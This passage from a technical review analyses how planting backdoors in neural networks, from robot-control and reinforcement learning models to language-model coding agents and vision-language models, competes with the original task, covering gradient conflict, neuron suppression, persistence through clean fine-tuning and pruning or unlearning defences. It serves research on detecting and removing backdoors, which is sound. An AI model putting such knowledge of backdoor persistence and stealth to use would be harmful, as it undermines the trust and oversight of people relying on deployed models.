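| Between 0.4 and 2.5 | Falls | Falls |
| Above 2.5 | Rises | Falls |

When the two tasks conflict, a small training step can raise one task's loss but not both, because the step descends the gradient of their weighted sum and so lowers that sum.

At 5% poisoning, $\lambda$ is about 0.053. The original-task loss would rise only if the backdoor gradient were more than 47 times as long as the clean one. Chen and colleagues don't report the gradients' lengths. If they were equally long, each step would still make about 98% as much progress on the original task as a step of clean training. The backdoor loss would rise, which fits BadNet's attack success rate of 0.8% but not its clean success of 4.5%.

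In real training, the steps may be too large for the approximation to hold, the batches are noisy, and the optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Both losses can then stay high, and conflict between the tasks may contribute. But a model that ignored the poisoned 5% could have come close to the clean model's 91.5%, so conflict alone doesn't explain why training didn't reach that solution.

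The high final losses show that training failed but don't identify the cause. Chen and colleagues cite them as evidence that the failures came from the optimization itself and not from implementation mistakes, but a programming error or a badly chosen learning rate could also have produced them.

Other results in the same paper also count against a single explanation. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of their attack meant to prevent conflict, attack success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 84.7% to 3.2%, but clean success stayed at 88.1%. On LIBERO-Spatial, two versions of that part that worked poorly gave attack success of 22.7% and 14.2%, with clean success of 87.1% and 89.0%. In all three cases, the model learned its original task but didn't reliably learn the backdoor. They don't report cosines for these runs, but if conflict did return, it harmed only the backdoor.

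A separate test also suggests that BadVLA's low scores without the trigger are not a general property of the attack. On a single instruction, to pick up a black bowl, it scored 95.1% without the trigger, far above its 17.5% on LIBERO-Spatial. Part of the difference could be because the instruction was easy, and the test may have used a version of BadVLA with more control over training.

Huang and colleagues give better evidence that conflict can affect both tasks, because they changed the training as well as measuring the conflict. With a shared adapter, clean updates interfered with the backdoor in 62.0% of cases, and backdoor updates interfered with the original task in 56.0%. Giving each kind of data its own adapter lowered these rates to 41.0% and 47.0%. Attack success rose from 68.8% to 74.6%, while clean success barely changed, from 89.2% to 89.4%. With only 1% of the data poisoned,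 separate adapters helped the backdoor more than the original task, as expected from the arithmetic.

A further correction limited backdoor updates that would raise the original-task loss. Interference with the original task fell from 47.0% to 21.0%, and clean success rose to 92.2%. With 500 test runs for each model, this gain of 2.8 points is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. The complete method raised the mean cosine from −0.103 to 0.091 and clean success to 95.2%, a total gain of six points, which is too large to attribute to chance. But it also keeps the model's clean actions close to a reference model's, so the weaker conflict may not be the only reason for the gain.

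### Different learning speeds

The balance between the tasks can also shift during training, because a model may learn one of them faster. Gu, Fu and colleagues found this convergence imbalance in BERT, a language model, while training adapters to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Half the examples were poisoned, with nonsense words such as "cf" as triggers. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones and reached a lower level. Gu, Fu and colleagues suggest that a trigger is easy to learn because the same few words keep recurring, whereas reviews express opinions in many ways.

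As a model learns the backdoor, the backdoor gradient usually shrinks, and so does its effect on the original task. After 800 steps, the backdoor gradient was much smaller than the clean one in adapters that ran in parallel with the model's layers, but the two were similar in size in the other type of adapter. Where the backdoor gradient shrinks early, most of the interference should come early, and further training gives performance on the original task time to recover.

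Chen and colleagues describe the opposite effect, in which the clean task overwhelms the backdoor. The poisoning rate alone may explain the difference, since backdoor examples made up half of the data in one study and 5% in the other. Attaching one label to a nonsense word is also easier than learning a sequence of robot movements.

In the film-review experiments, the conflict seems to have harmed the backdoor more than the original task. After training the backdoor, Gu, Fu and colleagues retrained the adapters on a different set of clean reviews. Removing the opposing parts of the two gradients in the upper layers during backdoor training raised the attack success rate after retraining by five to nine points and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. However, they measured accuracy only after the clean retraining, which could have repaired earlier damage.

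A model can also be slow to learn a backdoor when the two tasks don't conflict. In *BadCLIP++*, a study of models that match images with captions, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) argue that clean gradients dominate at low poisoning rates because there are so many more of them. They call this gradient dilution. Even if the clean and backdoor gradients were orthogonal, as they nearly are in some reinforcement learning agents, the model would learn the backdoor slowly because so few examples teach it.

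Liang and colleagues also claim to prove that, under certain assumptions, the clean and backdoor gradients can point the same way within a limited region around the trained weights. Their training method is designed to keep the model in such a region. The proof therefore supports the view that conflict is avoidable, but it doesn't show how common conflict is in ordinary backdoor training.

### What one measurement can predict

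The same inner product also predicts how clean training affects an existing backdoor, since a clean step changes the backdoor loss by $-\alpha\, g_{\text{orig}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}}$. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used it to study coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They divided it by the length of the backdoor gradient only, so the result still depends on the length of the clean gradient and isn't comparable with the cosines above.

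| Model size | Inner product divided by backdoor-gradient length | Attack success before clean fine-tuning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −0.121 | 100% | 8% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 100% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 100% | 7% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, as the negative values predicted, and the model with the value closest to zero kept the most of it. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. In a larger comparison, Zhan and colleagues varied this value while keeping the initial backdoor loss roughly constant. Backdoors with higher values generally survived better, though not at every step.

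The same values are a poor guide to how backdoor training had already affected performance on the original task. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 software tasks before backdoor training and 20 afterward. The 3-billion-parameter model went from none to eight, although the two models have almost the same value in the table. The backdoor may not have caused the larger model's decline, because that model's training data also contained ordinary agent steps, and clean fine-tuning on similar data later left it at 16 solved tasks. Without a matched control, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline the backdoor caused.

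Zhan and colleagues warn that the calculation describes only one small step from the current weights, and that both gradients change as training continues.

### Why the cosine tells little after convergence

The cosine is least informative in a model that has finished learning its original task. At a minimum of the original-task loss, the clean gradient is zero, so computing the cosine would mean dividing by zero. *BadGCL* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that learn from graphs, therefore defines the cosine only for nonzero gradients. Close to the minimum, the clean gradient from any one batch is mostly noise, so the sign of the cosine can change from batch to batch.

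The cosine can also be strongly negative when the original task is barely damaged. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, an original-task loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and a backdoor gradient of −1. At the starting point, $\theta = 0$, the clean gradient is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no change in the original-task loss. One backdoor step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.1. The clean gradient is now 0.1, opposite in sign to the backdoor gradient, so the cosine is −1, its lowest possible value. But the original-task loss has risen by only 0.005, and this rise comes from the loss's curvature, which the first-order formula ignores.

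At a minimum of the joint training loss, the original-task gradient and the weighted backdoor gradient cancel, so $g_{\text{orig}} = -\lambda g_{\text{bd}}$. Unless both gradients are zero, their cosine is −1, however well the model performs both tasks. A fall in the cosine during training may therefore be partly due to the model approaching this minimum.

Like backdoor training, fine-tuning a finished model on a harmless new task moves it away from its minimum and creates a clean gradient that points back. A useful control would measure the cosine between the gradients of the original task and a harmless second task, starting from the same weights. Neither of the studies of robot-control models reports this comparison, so their cosines can't show that a backdoor conflicts with the original task more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

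## How can a neuron the original task needs be suppressed?

Backdoor training can suppress a useful neuron by changing its input weights, by switching it off, or by changing how later layers use its output. Arithmetic on a single neuron shows how each can happen, but the evidence from real networks is mostly indirect. A backdoor can also lower accuracy without suppressing any neurons.

### One neuron, step by step

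The outline neuron in the traffic-sign network pushes the output towards "stop", so backdoor training can lower its activation on stop signs with the yellow square. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, one that is 1 when the outline is present and one that is 1 when the square is present. Its weights are (1, 0), its bias is 0 and it uses the ReLU, so its activation is 1 on both the clean input (1, 0) and the triggered input (1, 1).

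While the neuron is active, the gradient of its activation for each weight equals the input on that weight, and the gradient for the bias is 1. On the triggered input all three are 1, so training subtracts the same amount, $s$, from both weights and the bias. Before the ReLU, the neuron's sums are then

$$\text{clean: } (1-s) - s = 1 - 2s$$

$$\text{triggered: } (1-s) - s - s = 1 - 3s$$

Training uses only the triggered input here, but the clean activation still falls two-thirds as fast as the triggered one because both inputs depend on the outline weight and the bias. With small steps, training stops at $s = 1/3$, when the triggered activation reaches zero and the clean activation has fallen to 1/3. A single step of $s = 0.4$ overshoots that point and leaves the clean activation at 0.2. A single step of $s = 1/2$ or more switches the neuron off for both inputs.

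| Training | Weights | Bias | Clean activation | Triggered activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small steps, triggered input only | (2/3, −1/3) | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One step of 0.4, triggered input only | (0.6, −0.4) | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One step of 0.5, triggered input only | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Small steps, both inputs | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the damage is avoidable. If training also includes the clean input and penalizes any change from its original activation of 1, small steps lead to weights of (1, −1), which solve both tasks. The clean activation still falls during training, to about 0.66 if the two squared errors count equally, before it returns to 1. A measurement in the middle of training would therefore find interference that later disappears.

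Without clean examples, the damage grows with the overlap between the two inputs. If the clean input has $m$ active features and the trigger adds $k$ more, all of size 1, lowering the triggered activation from 1 to 0 lowers the clean activation by

$$\frac{m+1}{m+k+1}$$

With nine clean features and one trigger feature, the neuron keeps only 1/11 of its clean activation.

Later clean training can repair a neuron that is still partly active, but the repair also weakens the backdoor. If clean training starts from the weights in the second row of the table, it raises the outline weight and the bias by 1/3 each. The clean activation returns to 1, and the triggered activation rises from 0 to 2/3.

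### When a neuron stays off

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training input gets zero gradient, so training can't adjust its incoming weights. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on removing such neurons from networks, calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. After the step of 0.5, the outline neuron is inactive on both of its inputs, and neither clean nor poisoned examples can reactivate it.

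Ordinary training also kills neurons. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) names perhaps the most common cause as large weight updates from high learning rates or from momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) lists large negative biases as another cause. Both causes are present in the example, where one large step also lowers the bias to −0.5.

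*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the learning rate can determine whether neurons stay active in a small network with one hidden layer of $2k$ ReLU neurons. Under the theorem's conditions, a learning rate of 1 or more makes every neuron inactive on every input, while a rate of $1/k$ or less leaves at least one neuron active on each input. The theorem doesn't directly predict the effect of poisoned data because the paper studies noisy labels, whereas the wrong labels in a backdoor follow a rule that the network can learn.

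Switching off a neuron may not be permanent. In the two-input example, a stronger outline signal, such as the input (3, 0), would still give the switched-off neuron a sum of 1, and its gradient could restore the weights. Earlier layers may also change and send the neuron different inputs. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ReLU neurons are often inactive at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training.

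### Four routes to suppression

| Route | What changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten weights | The neuron responds less to clean inputs | Derived for backdoor training; observed when researchers replace weights directly |
| Neuron switched off | The neuron outputs zero on clean inputs | Observed in ordinary training; derived for backdoor training |
| Cancellation by later layers | The neuron responds as before, but its output no longer has the same effect | Derived |
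| Rescaling by normalization | The network shrinks the neuron's clean signal | Derived for backdoor training; a related effect observed with other altered inputs |

For training to overwrite the original task, the backdoor must use weights that task needs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives indirect evidence of such sharing in spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The poisoned examples kept their correct labels. Pruning removed neurons from the second-to-last layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. Attack success didn't change in three combinations of dataset and network, and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The paper concludes that the trigger acts through neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. The results fit that conclusion but don't show that those neurons had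 become any worse at processing clean inputs.

Suppose training can adjust only the outline neuron's output weight, which starts at 1. The neuron's activation is 1 on both the clean and the triggered input, so reducing its contribution to zero on one input does the same on the other. A second neuron that fires on both inputs and has an output weight of −1 would cancel that contribution even if the outline neuron's own weights never changed. In either case, the outline neuron's clean activation is still 1, so a researcher who looked only at activations would miss the suppression.

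Normalization layers can shrink a neuron's signal in another way. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from the neuron's sum and divides the result by a standard deviation, both estimated during training. Suppose the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean inputs, but averages 20 on triggered ones with the same spread. At 1% poisoning, the variance over all the data is

$$1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 20^2 = 4.96$$

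The standard deviation is therefore about 2.2, and dividing by it reduces the clean signal to about 45% of its former size. Training can reverse this reduction by raising the learned scale that batch normalization applies after the division. Layer normalization computes its statistics separately for each input, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would not rescale clean inputs in this way.

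The closest measurements come from adversarial inputs, which are images changed slightly to make a trained network misclassify them. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), a network for handwritten digits classified 7% of such images correctly using its stored normalization statistics and 69% using statistics computed from the current batch. Unsuitable statistics can therefore greatly reduce accuracy. That experiment changed the inputs after training, whereas poisoned examples would change the statistics during training.

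### Competition in reinforcement learning agents

Ma and colleagues offer the most developed account of how a backdoor and an original task might compete for weights. Their study covers 14,664 cases, each a combination of task, attack, training technique and random seed. Each agent learned one of nine control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft or moving a simulated robot. The attacks poisoned at most 0.4% of the training data.

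These networks use tanh instead of ReLU, so their neurons can't die in the same way. Tanh flattens out as its output approaches −1 or 1. At a sum of 3, its slope is about 1% of its maximum, so a neuron pushed that far gives almost the same output on many inputs and recovers slowly.

Ma and colleagues compared backdoor training with conventional training on three quantities:

- **Weight magnitude** is the root mean square of all the weights in the network's linear layers, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum w^2}$, where $N$ is the number of weights.
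- **Effective rank** measures how many directions a weight matrix uses. The matrix's singular values give its strength in each direction. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th value in their sum, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k)$. Two equal values give 2, and values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75. The study computes it for the second-to-last linear layer and divides by the layer's width.
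- **Loss sharpness** is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A high value means that the loss rises steeply in at least one direction.

Under backdoor training, the range (maximum minus minimum) was 98.63% wider for weight magnitude, 19.16% wider for effective rank and 635.22% wider for loss sharpness.

Ma and colleagues take these figures as a sign that backdoors make training less stable. But a wider range doesn't mean a higher average, and ranges tend to widen as the number of runs grows, so the comparison is fair only if both groups had the same number of runs. Sharpness values also differed greatly in scale between backdoor tasks, running from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one and from about −25,800 to 36,400 in another. If the 635.22% figure for sharpness pools such tasks, those with the largest values dominate it. Partly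 for this reason, Ma and colleagues switched to ranks when they compared training techniques. The negative values are also related to the estimation method, power iteration, which looks for the eigenvalue of largest magnitude, whatever its sign. Some of the values may therefore reflect downward curvature instead of a steep rise.

None of the three quantities identifies a suppressed neuron. Weight magnitude, for example, fails for the single ReLU neuron. The root mean square of its two weights is 0.71 before backdoor training, 0.53 when the neuron is partly suppressed, 0.50 when it is off, and 1.00 in the solution that does no damage.

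#### The pathway account

Ma and colleagues explain their results with activation pathways, by which they mean subnetworks of connected parameters that perform some function. When an agent learns both tasks from the start, the two sets of pathways form together, while the weights are still flexible enough to accommodate both. A trained agent has larger weights that already serve the original task. Injecting a backdoor after training means building it into those weights, which should make the competition stronger.

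They also argue that the original task is more fragile than the backdoor because it involves complex decisions that need many parameters to work together, while the backdoor needs only a few and can form again quickly after a disturbance. As evidence that the backdoor is concentrated in a few parameters, they plot the weights in one layer, where a small number are clearly larger in the backdoored agent. The plot doesn't show whether the backdoor depends on those weights.

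The scores without any added technique give this account mixed support. A clean score of 0 means the agent did no better than a random one, and 1 means it reached its target.

| Tasks | Clean score, trained from scratch | Clean score, post-training | Attack success, trained from scratch | Attack success, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.736 |
| Physics control | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.608 | 0.234 |
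| Robots | 0.867 | 0.745 | 0.595 | 0.178 |

Only the robot tasks had a lower clean score after post-training injection, so there is no sign of stronger interference with the original task in the other two groups. However, scores are capped at 1, so they would not show a loss in an agent that stayed above its target. The backdoor did much worse after post-training injection in the physics and robot tasks. This fits the idea that a fully trained network has little room for a new behaviour, although here it was mainly the backdoor that performed worse, not the original task.

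The robots' score of 0.745 also has no matched control. Agents without a backdoor averaged 0.989 over all nine tasks, but they were trained conventionally, not by further training finished agents.

The claim about fragility depends on how one measures the losses. These are the effects of weight clipping, which caps the size of the weights, in post-training injection:

| Tasks | Clean score | Attack success |
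|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 1.000 to 0.871 | 0.736 to 0.604 |
| Physics control | 1.000 to 0.873 | 0.234 to 0.276 |
| Robots | 0.745 to 0.544 | 0.178 to 0.096 |

In the robot tasks, the clean score fell by 0.201 and attack success by 0.082. Relative to their starting values, though, attack success fell more, by 46% compared with 27% for the clean score. In classic control, the two fell by almost the same number of points. Only the physics tasks clearly fit the claim.

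Clipping may also harm a finished agent whether or not it has a backdoor. Ma and colleagues checked for this in conventional training, where none of the seven techniques changed the average score by more than 0.012. But an agent that trains under a cap from the start can learn to work within it, so this result may not hold for a finished agent, which has large weights that clipping suddenly cuts.

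#### Gradients and sharpness

In a case that Ma and colleagues call typical, they compared the gradients for 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. The cosine between that state's gradient and those of the ordinary states was close to zero, so a small step that teaches the backdoor would leave the original-task loss almost unchanged. This result seems at first to contradict the idea of competition.

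The backdoor and the original task can still compete when their gradients are orthogonal, because a larger step can raise the original-task loss through that loss's curvature. The sharpness figures can't be used to confirm this, because they measure the strongest curvature found in any direction, which may not be the backdoor's direction.

One of the seven techniques, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), gives a partial test. It trains a network towards regions where the loss is flatter. When SAM was used in post-training injection, the robots' average clean score rose from 0.745 to 0.814 and attack success rose from 0.178 to 0.326. Ma and colleagues conclude that flatter solutions ease the competition. The gains on both tasks fit that conclusion, but the clean scores varied by about 0.23 around their averages, and in classic control attack success fell from 0.736 to 0.684.

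SAM had the opposite effect on clean performance in additional experiments with several agents in one environment. When the agents learned both tasks from scratch, SAM lowered the clean score in all four comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.096. Agents trained with SAM but no backdoor scored 1.000 every time, so SAM alone doesn't explain the drop. Ma and colleagues suggest that the backdoor formed so quickly that it dominated training. This is good evidence that the two tasks can interfere. But under this account, SAM eases the competition in one setting and worsens it in another, and the account gives no way to predict which will happen.

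The same paper proves that SAM gives a poisoned example more influence on the weights along the direction of the backdoor gradient. The proof assumes that all poisoned examples have gradients in the same direction, and that the loss's curvature doesn't link that direction to the rest of the gradient. It doesn't cover performance on the original task.

The takeover of original-task pathways is an interpretation of the scores, ranges and gradient angles measured in this study. No experiment tracked a neuron that the original task needed through backdoor training and measured how it changed.

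### Lost capacity and false activations

Researchers can observe the effect of overwritten weights directly by replacing the weights themselves. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a narrow strip of a trained image classifier, usually one channel wide, with a small network that responds to a trigger. A channel is an image network's counterpart of a neuron, and it detects the same pattern everywhere in the picture. They did not train the rest of the classifier any further.

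Qi and colleagues say clean accuracy falls because the classifier loses whatever the replaced channels contributed, and because the inserted part sometimes responds to images without the trigger. A wide network has more channels than it needs, but a compact one may depend on every channel it has.

In one experiment they placed the same inserted part at ten random positions in each of three classifiers for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories:

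| Network | Clean accuracy before | Lowest after | Highest after | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.36% | 69.30% | 72.78% | 1.28 points |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 59.02% | 75.10% | 5.68 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.88% | 38.97% | 64.10% | 13.56 points |

The inserted part has no connections to the channels beside it, so it gives the same output for a given photograph wherever it is placed. Most of the variation within each row must therefore come from the channels it replaced. Attack success was above 99% at every position, so it did not indicate how much performance on the original task had dropped.

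The loss of clean accuracy can also vary widely between networks of the same design. Qi and colleagues trained ten ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 and replaced part of each with the same backdoor component. One network lost 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy and another lost 65.5. This replacement was abrupt, whereas gradual backdoor training with clean examples could move useful functions to other channels before they are lost.

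False activations were easier to see when the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image, because the inserted part could not recognise the filter reliably. Qi and colleagues varied how strongly the inserted part influenced the output of VGG-16. At the weakest setting, attack success was 17.97% and clean accuracy was 70.21%. At the strongest, they were 92.36% and 63.01%. The same channels were replaced in both cases, so false activations account for the 7.2-point drop in clean accuracy.

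This can happen without any needed neuron being suppressed, because the inserted part can outweigh the channels that support the correct answer even if those channels work as before. The share of images with the right label in the top five fits this explanation, since it fell by only 0.21 points between the two settings, from 90.07% to 89.86%. A false activation raises one wrong label above the right one, which usually moves the right label down one place. In the ResNet-101 experiment, by contrast, the median loss was 5.68 points for the top label and 2.47 points for the top five. Many correct labels in that experiment must have dropped several places, as expected if the network had lost channels it needed.

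## Do the two tasks use the same neurons?

The number of neurons the two tasks share partly determines how much of the original task a backdoor can overwrite. In backdoored networks, some neurons matter to only one task and others matter to both. The measured overlap depends on whether researchers examine single weights, whole neurons or patterns spread across many neurons.

### Separate parts or shared parts

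Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, treat the two tasks as using separate parameters. They divide the parameters into a clean set $\theta_c$, a backdoor set $\theta_b$ and a shared set, and assume that the shared set can be ignored. The training objective then splits into two independent parts:

$$\min_{\theta_c,\,\theta_b}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\theta_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_b)$$

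The backdoor loss has no gradient for the parameters in $\theta_c$, so no backdoor step can raise the original-task loss. The only possible harm to the original task is reduced capacity, because it can't use the parameters in $\theta_b$.

It is plausible that the backdoor and the original task use largely separate neurons. Backdoored image classifiers usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and wide networks have spare channels. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary data, training puts little pressure on the network to link it to ordinary features. Ma and colleagues also found a few unusually large weights in one layer of a backdoored agent, as one would expect if a small group of parameters held the backdoor.

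Li, Jiang and Yi make their assumption because attackers design backdoors to preserve clean performance. But preserving it doesn't require separate neurons. The outline neuron with weights (1, −1), which the yellow square switches off, serves both tasks without reducing performance on either.

The opposing view is that many neurons serve both tasks, as the output layer does. Adapting an existing feature may take fewer training steps than building a new one, but learning the backdoor this way may make the model worse at its original task.

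The measurements by Li, Jiang and Yi themselves count against complete separation. They studied filters, the groups of weights that each produce one channel of an image network. For each filter, they calculated how much each loss rises when the filter's weights are set to zero:

$$\text{clean loss change} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\text{without the filter}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\text{with it})$$

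$$\text{backdoor loss change} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\text{without the filter}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\text{with it})$$

They used ResNet18 networks with backdoors from six different attacks, and sorted the filters into four kinds:

| Kind of filter | Original-task loss after deletion | Backdoor loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Backdoor | Hardly changes | Rises |
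| Hybrid | Rises | Rises |
| Redundant | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

Li, Jiang and Yi reconcile hybrid filters with their assumption that the two tasks share nothing by using "neuron" to mean part of a filter. A hybrid filter then contains some clean neurons and some backdoor neurons. Similarly, in the outline neuron, the weight of 1 serves the original task and the weight of −1 serves only the backdoor. Their assumption is therefore about something close to individual weights, and a whole channel can still serve both tasks.

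Li, Jiang and Yi also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the original task. They explain this by saying the backdoor adds weights to a filter. But the same pattern would appear if the backdoor had replaced useful weights with others of similar size, because the filter would then be less important to the original task than the size of its weights suggests. Researchers can't tell which happened from the finished network alone.

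### Making a network forget

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 used unlearning to examine backdoored image networks. Unlearning reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on chosen examples.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used a small set of clean images, such as 500 from CIFAR-10, to make backdoored networks unlearn their original task and then partly recover it. They first adjusted all the weights until accuracy on those images was close to chance. They then kept the weights fixed and trained one multiplier for each filter, between 0 and 1, to lower the loss on the clean images again. They treated filters whose multipliers fell close to zero as backdoor filters and deleted them from the original backdoored network.

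In some networks backdoored with the BadNets attack, deleting 41 neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 0.20% with no significant loss of clean accuracy. This is strong evidence that a small part of those networks carried the backdoor. The preserved clean accuracy is weaker evidence that the two tasks use separate neurons, because the method stops deleting neurons before clean accuracy drops unacceptably.

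Li, Lyu and colleagues think that the recovery step repurposes dormant backdoor neurons to replace the clean features that the network has forgotten. If so, the same neurons can serve either task, and the tasks could compete for them. But the multipliers are odd evidence for this, because a filter multiplied by almost zero contributes almost nothing to any task. The multipliers show more directly that clean accuracy recovered when training turned these filters down, which suggests that the filters had been causing wrong answers on clean images. This fits with the networks' behavior after unlearning, when they tended to give every clean image the attacker's label.

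Even if the neurons took on a clean function during recovery, they may not have had one before the backdoor training. Li, Lyu and colleagues describe the parameters as a clean set and a backdoor set, but note that the two may overlap.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, compared what happens when a network forgets its original task with what happens when it forgets its backdoor. They backdoored a version of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, using 10% poisoned data. Clean unlearning raised the loss on clean images until accuracy was about 10%, and poison unlearning did the same for triggered images and attack success. For each neuron $k$, they added up the absolute changes in its weights:

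$$\text{weight change}_k = \sum_i \left|\theta_{ki}^{\text{after}} - \theta_{ki}^{\text{before}}\right|$$

In the last convolutional layer, the neurons that changed most during clean unlearning also tended to change most during poison unlearning. The sharing view predicts this correlation, but a simpler possible explanation is that some neurons have large gradients on almost any data, so they change most whatever the network is unlearning. One could test this by making a clean network unlearn two unrelated categories, such as ships and frogs, and checking whether the correlation is just as strong.

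#### Do backdoor activations suppress clean ones?

Lin and colleagues also measured each neuron's average activation in the same layer. The highest average was 1.7053 in the backdoored network and 0.5676 in a clean one. Clean unlearning raised the activations on triggered images, and poison unlearning lowered them. Activations on clean images changed only slightly either way. They conclude that during clean unlearning, the rising activations on triggered images suppress the function of the clean activations and so reduce clean accuracy.

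The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. A neuron's response to a triggered image can't affect the network's answer to a separate image without the trigger, so the way the network processes clean images must also change. The small changes in clean activations could be enough, or the output layer could use those activations differently, which an average from the layer before it would not show.

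The experiment is also a poor model of how a network acquires a backdoor. Clean unlearning starts with a backdoored network and trains it to fail at its original task, and strengthening the backdoor may be an easy way to do that. Joint backdoor training starts without a backdoor and penalizes failures on the original task. Suppression seen during unlearning therefore may not happen during injection.

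Lin and colleagues built a defence on these results. They warn that the neurons it selects may also contribute to clean accuracy, so it resets only the weights that changed most in each neuron and then fine-tunes the network on clean data.

### Shared neurons, separate directions

Two tasks can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, and the original task depends on their sum while the backdoor depends on their difference. Deleting the first neuron changes the sum from $a+b$ to $b$ and the difference from $a-b$ to $-b$, which damages both tasks. Setting both activations to their average, $(a+b)/2$, keeps the sum the same and makes the difference zero, which removes only the backdoor. This is possible because the two tasks depend on orthogonal directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

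Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for separable directions of this kind in models that describe images and answer questions about them (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*). In most of their experiments, they fine-tuned only the adapter, the component that passes image features to the language model. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the weight update, then used singular value decomposition to break it into directions ordered by strength.

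Yang and colleagues measured the angles between the strongest directions of a backdoored update and those of an update from clean fine-tuning. An angle near 0° means both updates contain a direction, and an angle near 90° means only one does. In LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, most of the five strongest directions were within 30° of the clean update, but one was more than 70° away. All six attacks showed this pattern. Yang and colleagues call the directions with large angles "hijacked".

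With $\Delta W$ for the backdoored update and $D$ for a matrix whose columns are the hijacked directions, they corrected the weights as follows:

$$W_{\text{corrected}} = W_{\text{backdoored}} - \Delta W D D^\top$$

This reduced attack success to zero for all six attacks on LLaVA-1.5. When they instead kept only the update's hijacked directions, attack success was low. The backdoor therefore depended both on directions that serve the original task and on directions of its own.

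Yang and colleagues checked whether it mattered which directions they removed. In the table, the "most shared" directions are those closest to the clean update. The caption score is CIDEr, which is higher when a caption uses the same phrases as human-written ones.

| Attack | Directions removed | Attack success | Clean caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | None | 99.41% | 121.48 |
| | 3 hijacked | 0% | 125.85 |
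| | 3 most shared | 83.79% | 112.67 |
| WaNet | None | 98.63% | 121.48 |
| | 4 hijacked | 0% | 126.20 |
| | 4 most shared | 0% | 110.34 |
| TrojVLM | None | 100% | 107.66 |
| | 5 hijacked | 0% | 130.08 |
| | 5 most shared | 93.36% | 121.79 |

The BadNet results support separation between the two tasks, since removing the hijacked directions ended the backdoor, while removing the most shared ones mainly harmed the captions. Some of that harm may have come from removing more of the update, because the most shared directions made up 15.4% of its squared size and the hijacked ones only 3.4%. Removing the most shared directions also disabled the WaNet backdoor, so that backdoor must have depended on them too.

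The word "hijacked" implies that the backdoor took these directions from the original task. Yang and colleagues argue that it did because the backdoored and clean updates have nearly identical strengths across their directions, so the backdoor seems to redirect part of the update instead of adding to it. The geometry gives some support, because if one of the five strongest backdoored directions is missing from the clean five, one of the clean five must be missing from the backdoored five. But that direction might still appear lower in the backdoored update's list, or it might matter little to the task.

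The same correction raised the caption score of a clean fine-tuned model from 125.23 to 133.07. That gain of 7.84 points is larger than the gains of 4.37 for BadNet and 4.72 for WaNet, so the backdoored models' higher scores may not reflect recovery from interference. The method removes only directions more than 50° from its reference, so the clean model must have had some of those too, which means large angles are not unique to backdoors.

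TrojVLM's gain of 22.42 points is too large to explain this way. But removing the most shared directions also raised its score by 14.13 points, which means much of the drop could be reversed while the backdoor kept working. TrojVLM also trains with an extra loss term meant to preserve the meaning of captions, so the clean model is an imperfect control.

### Neurons and attention heads in language models

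*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that backdoors in language models cluster together and concentrate in the last layer. The model also uses that layer to produce every ordinary word, so a backdoor's location there doesn't show whether it uses different neurons from the original task.

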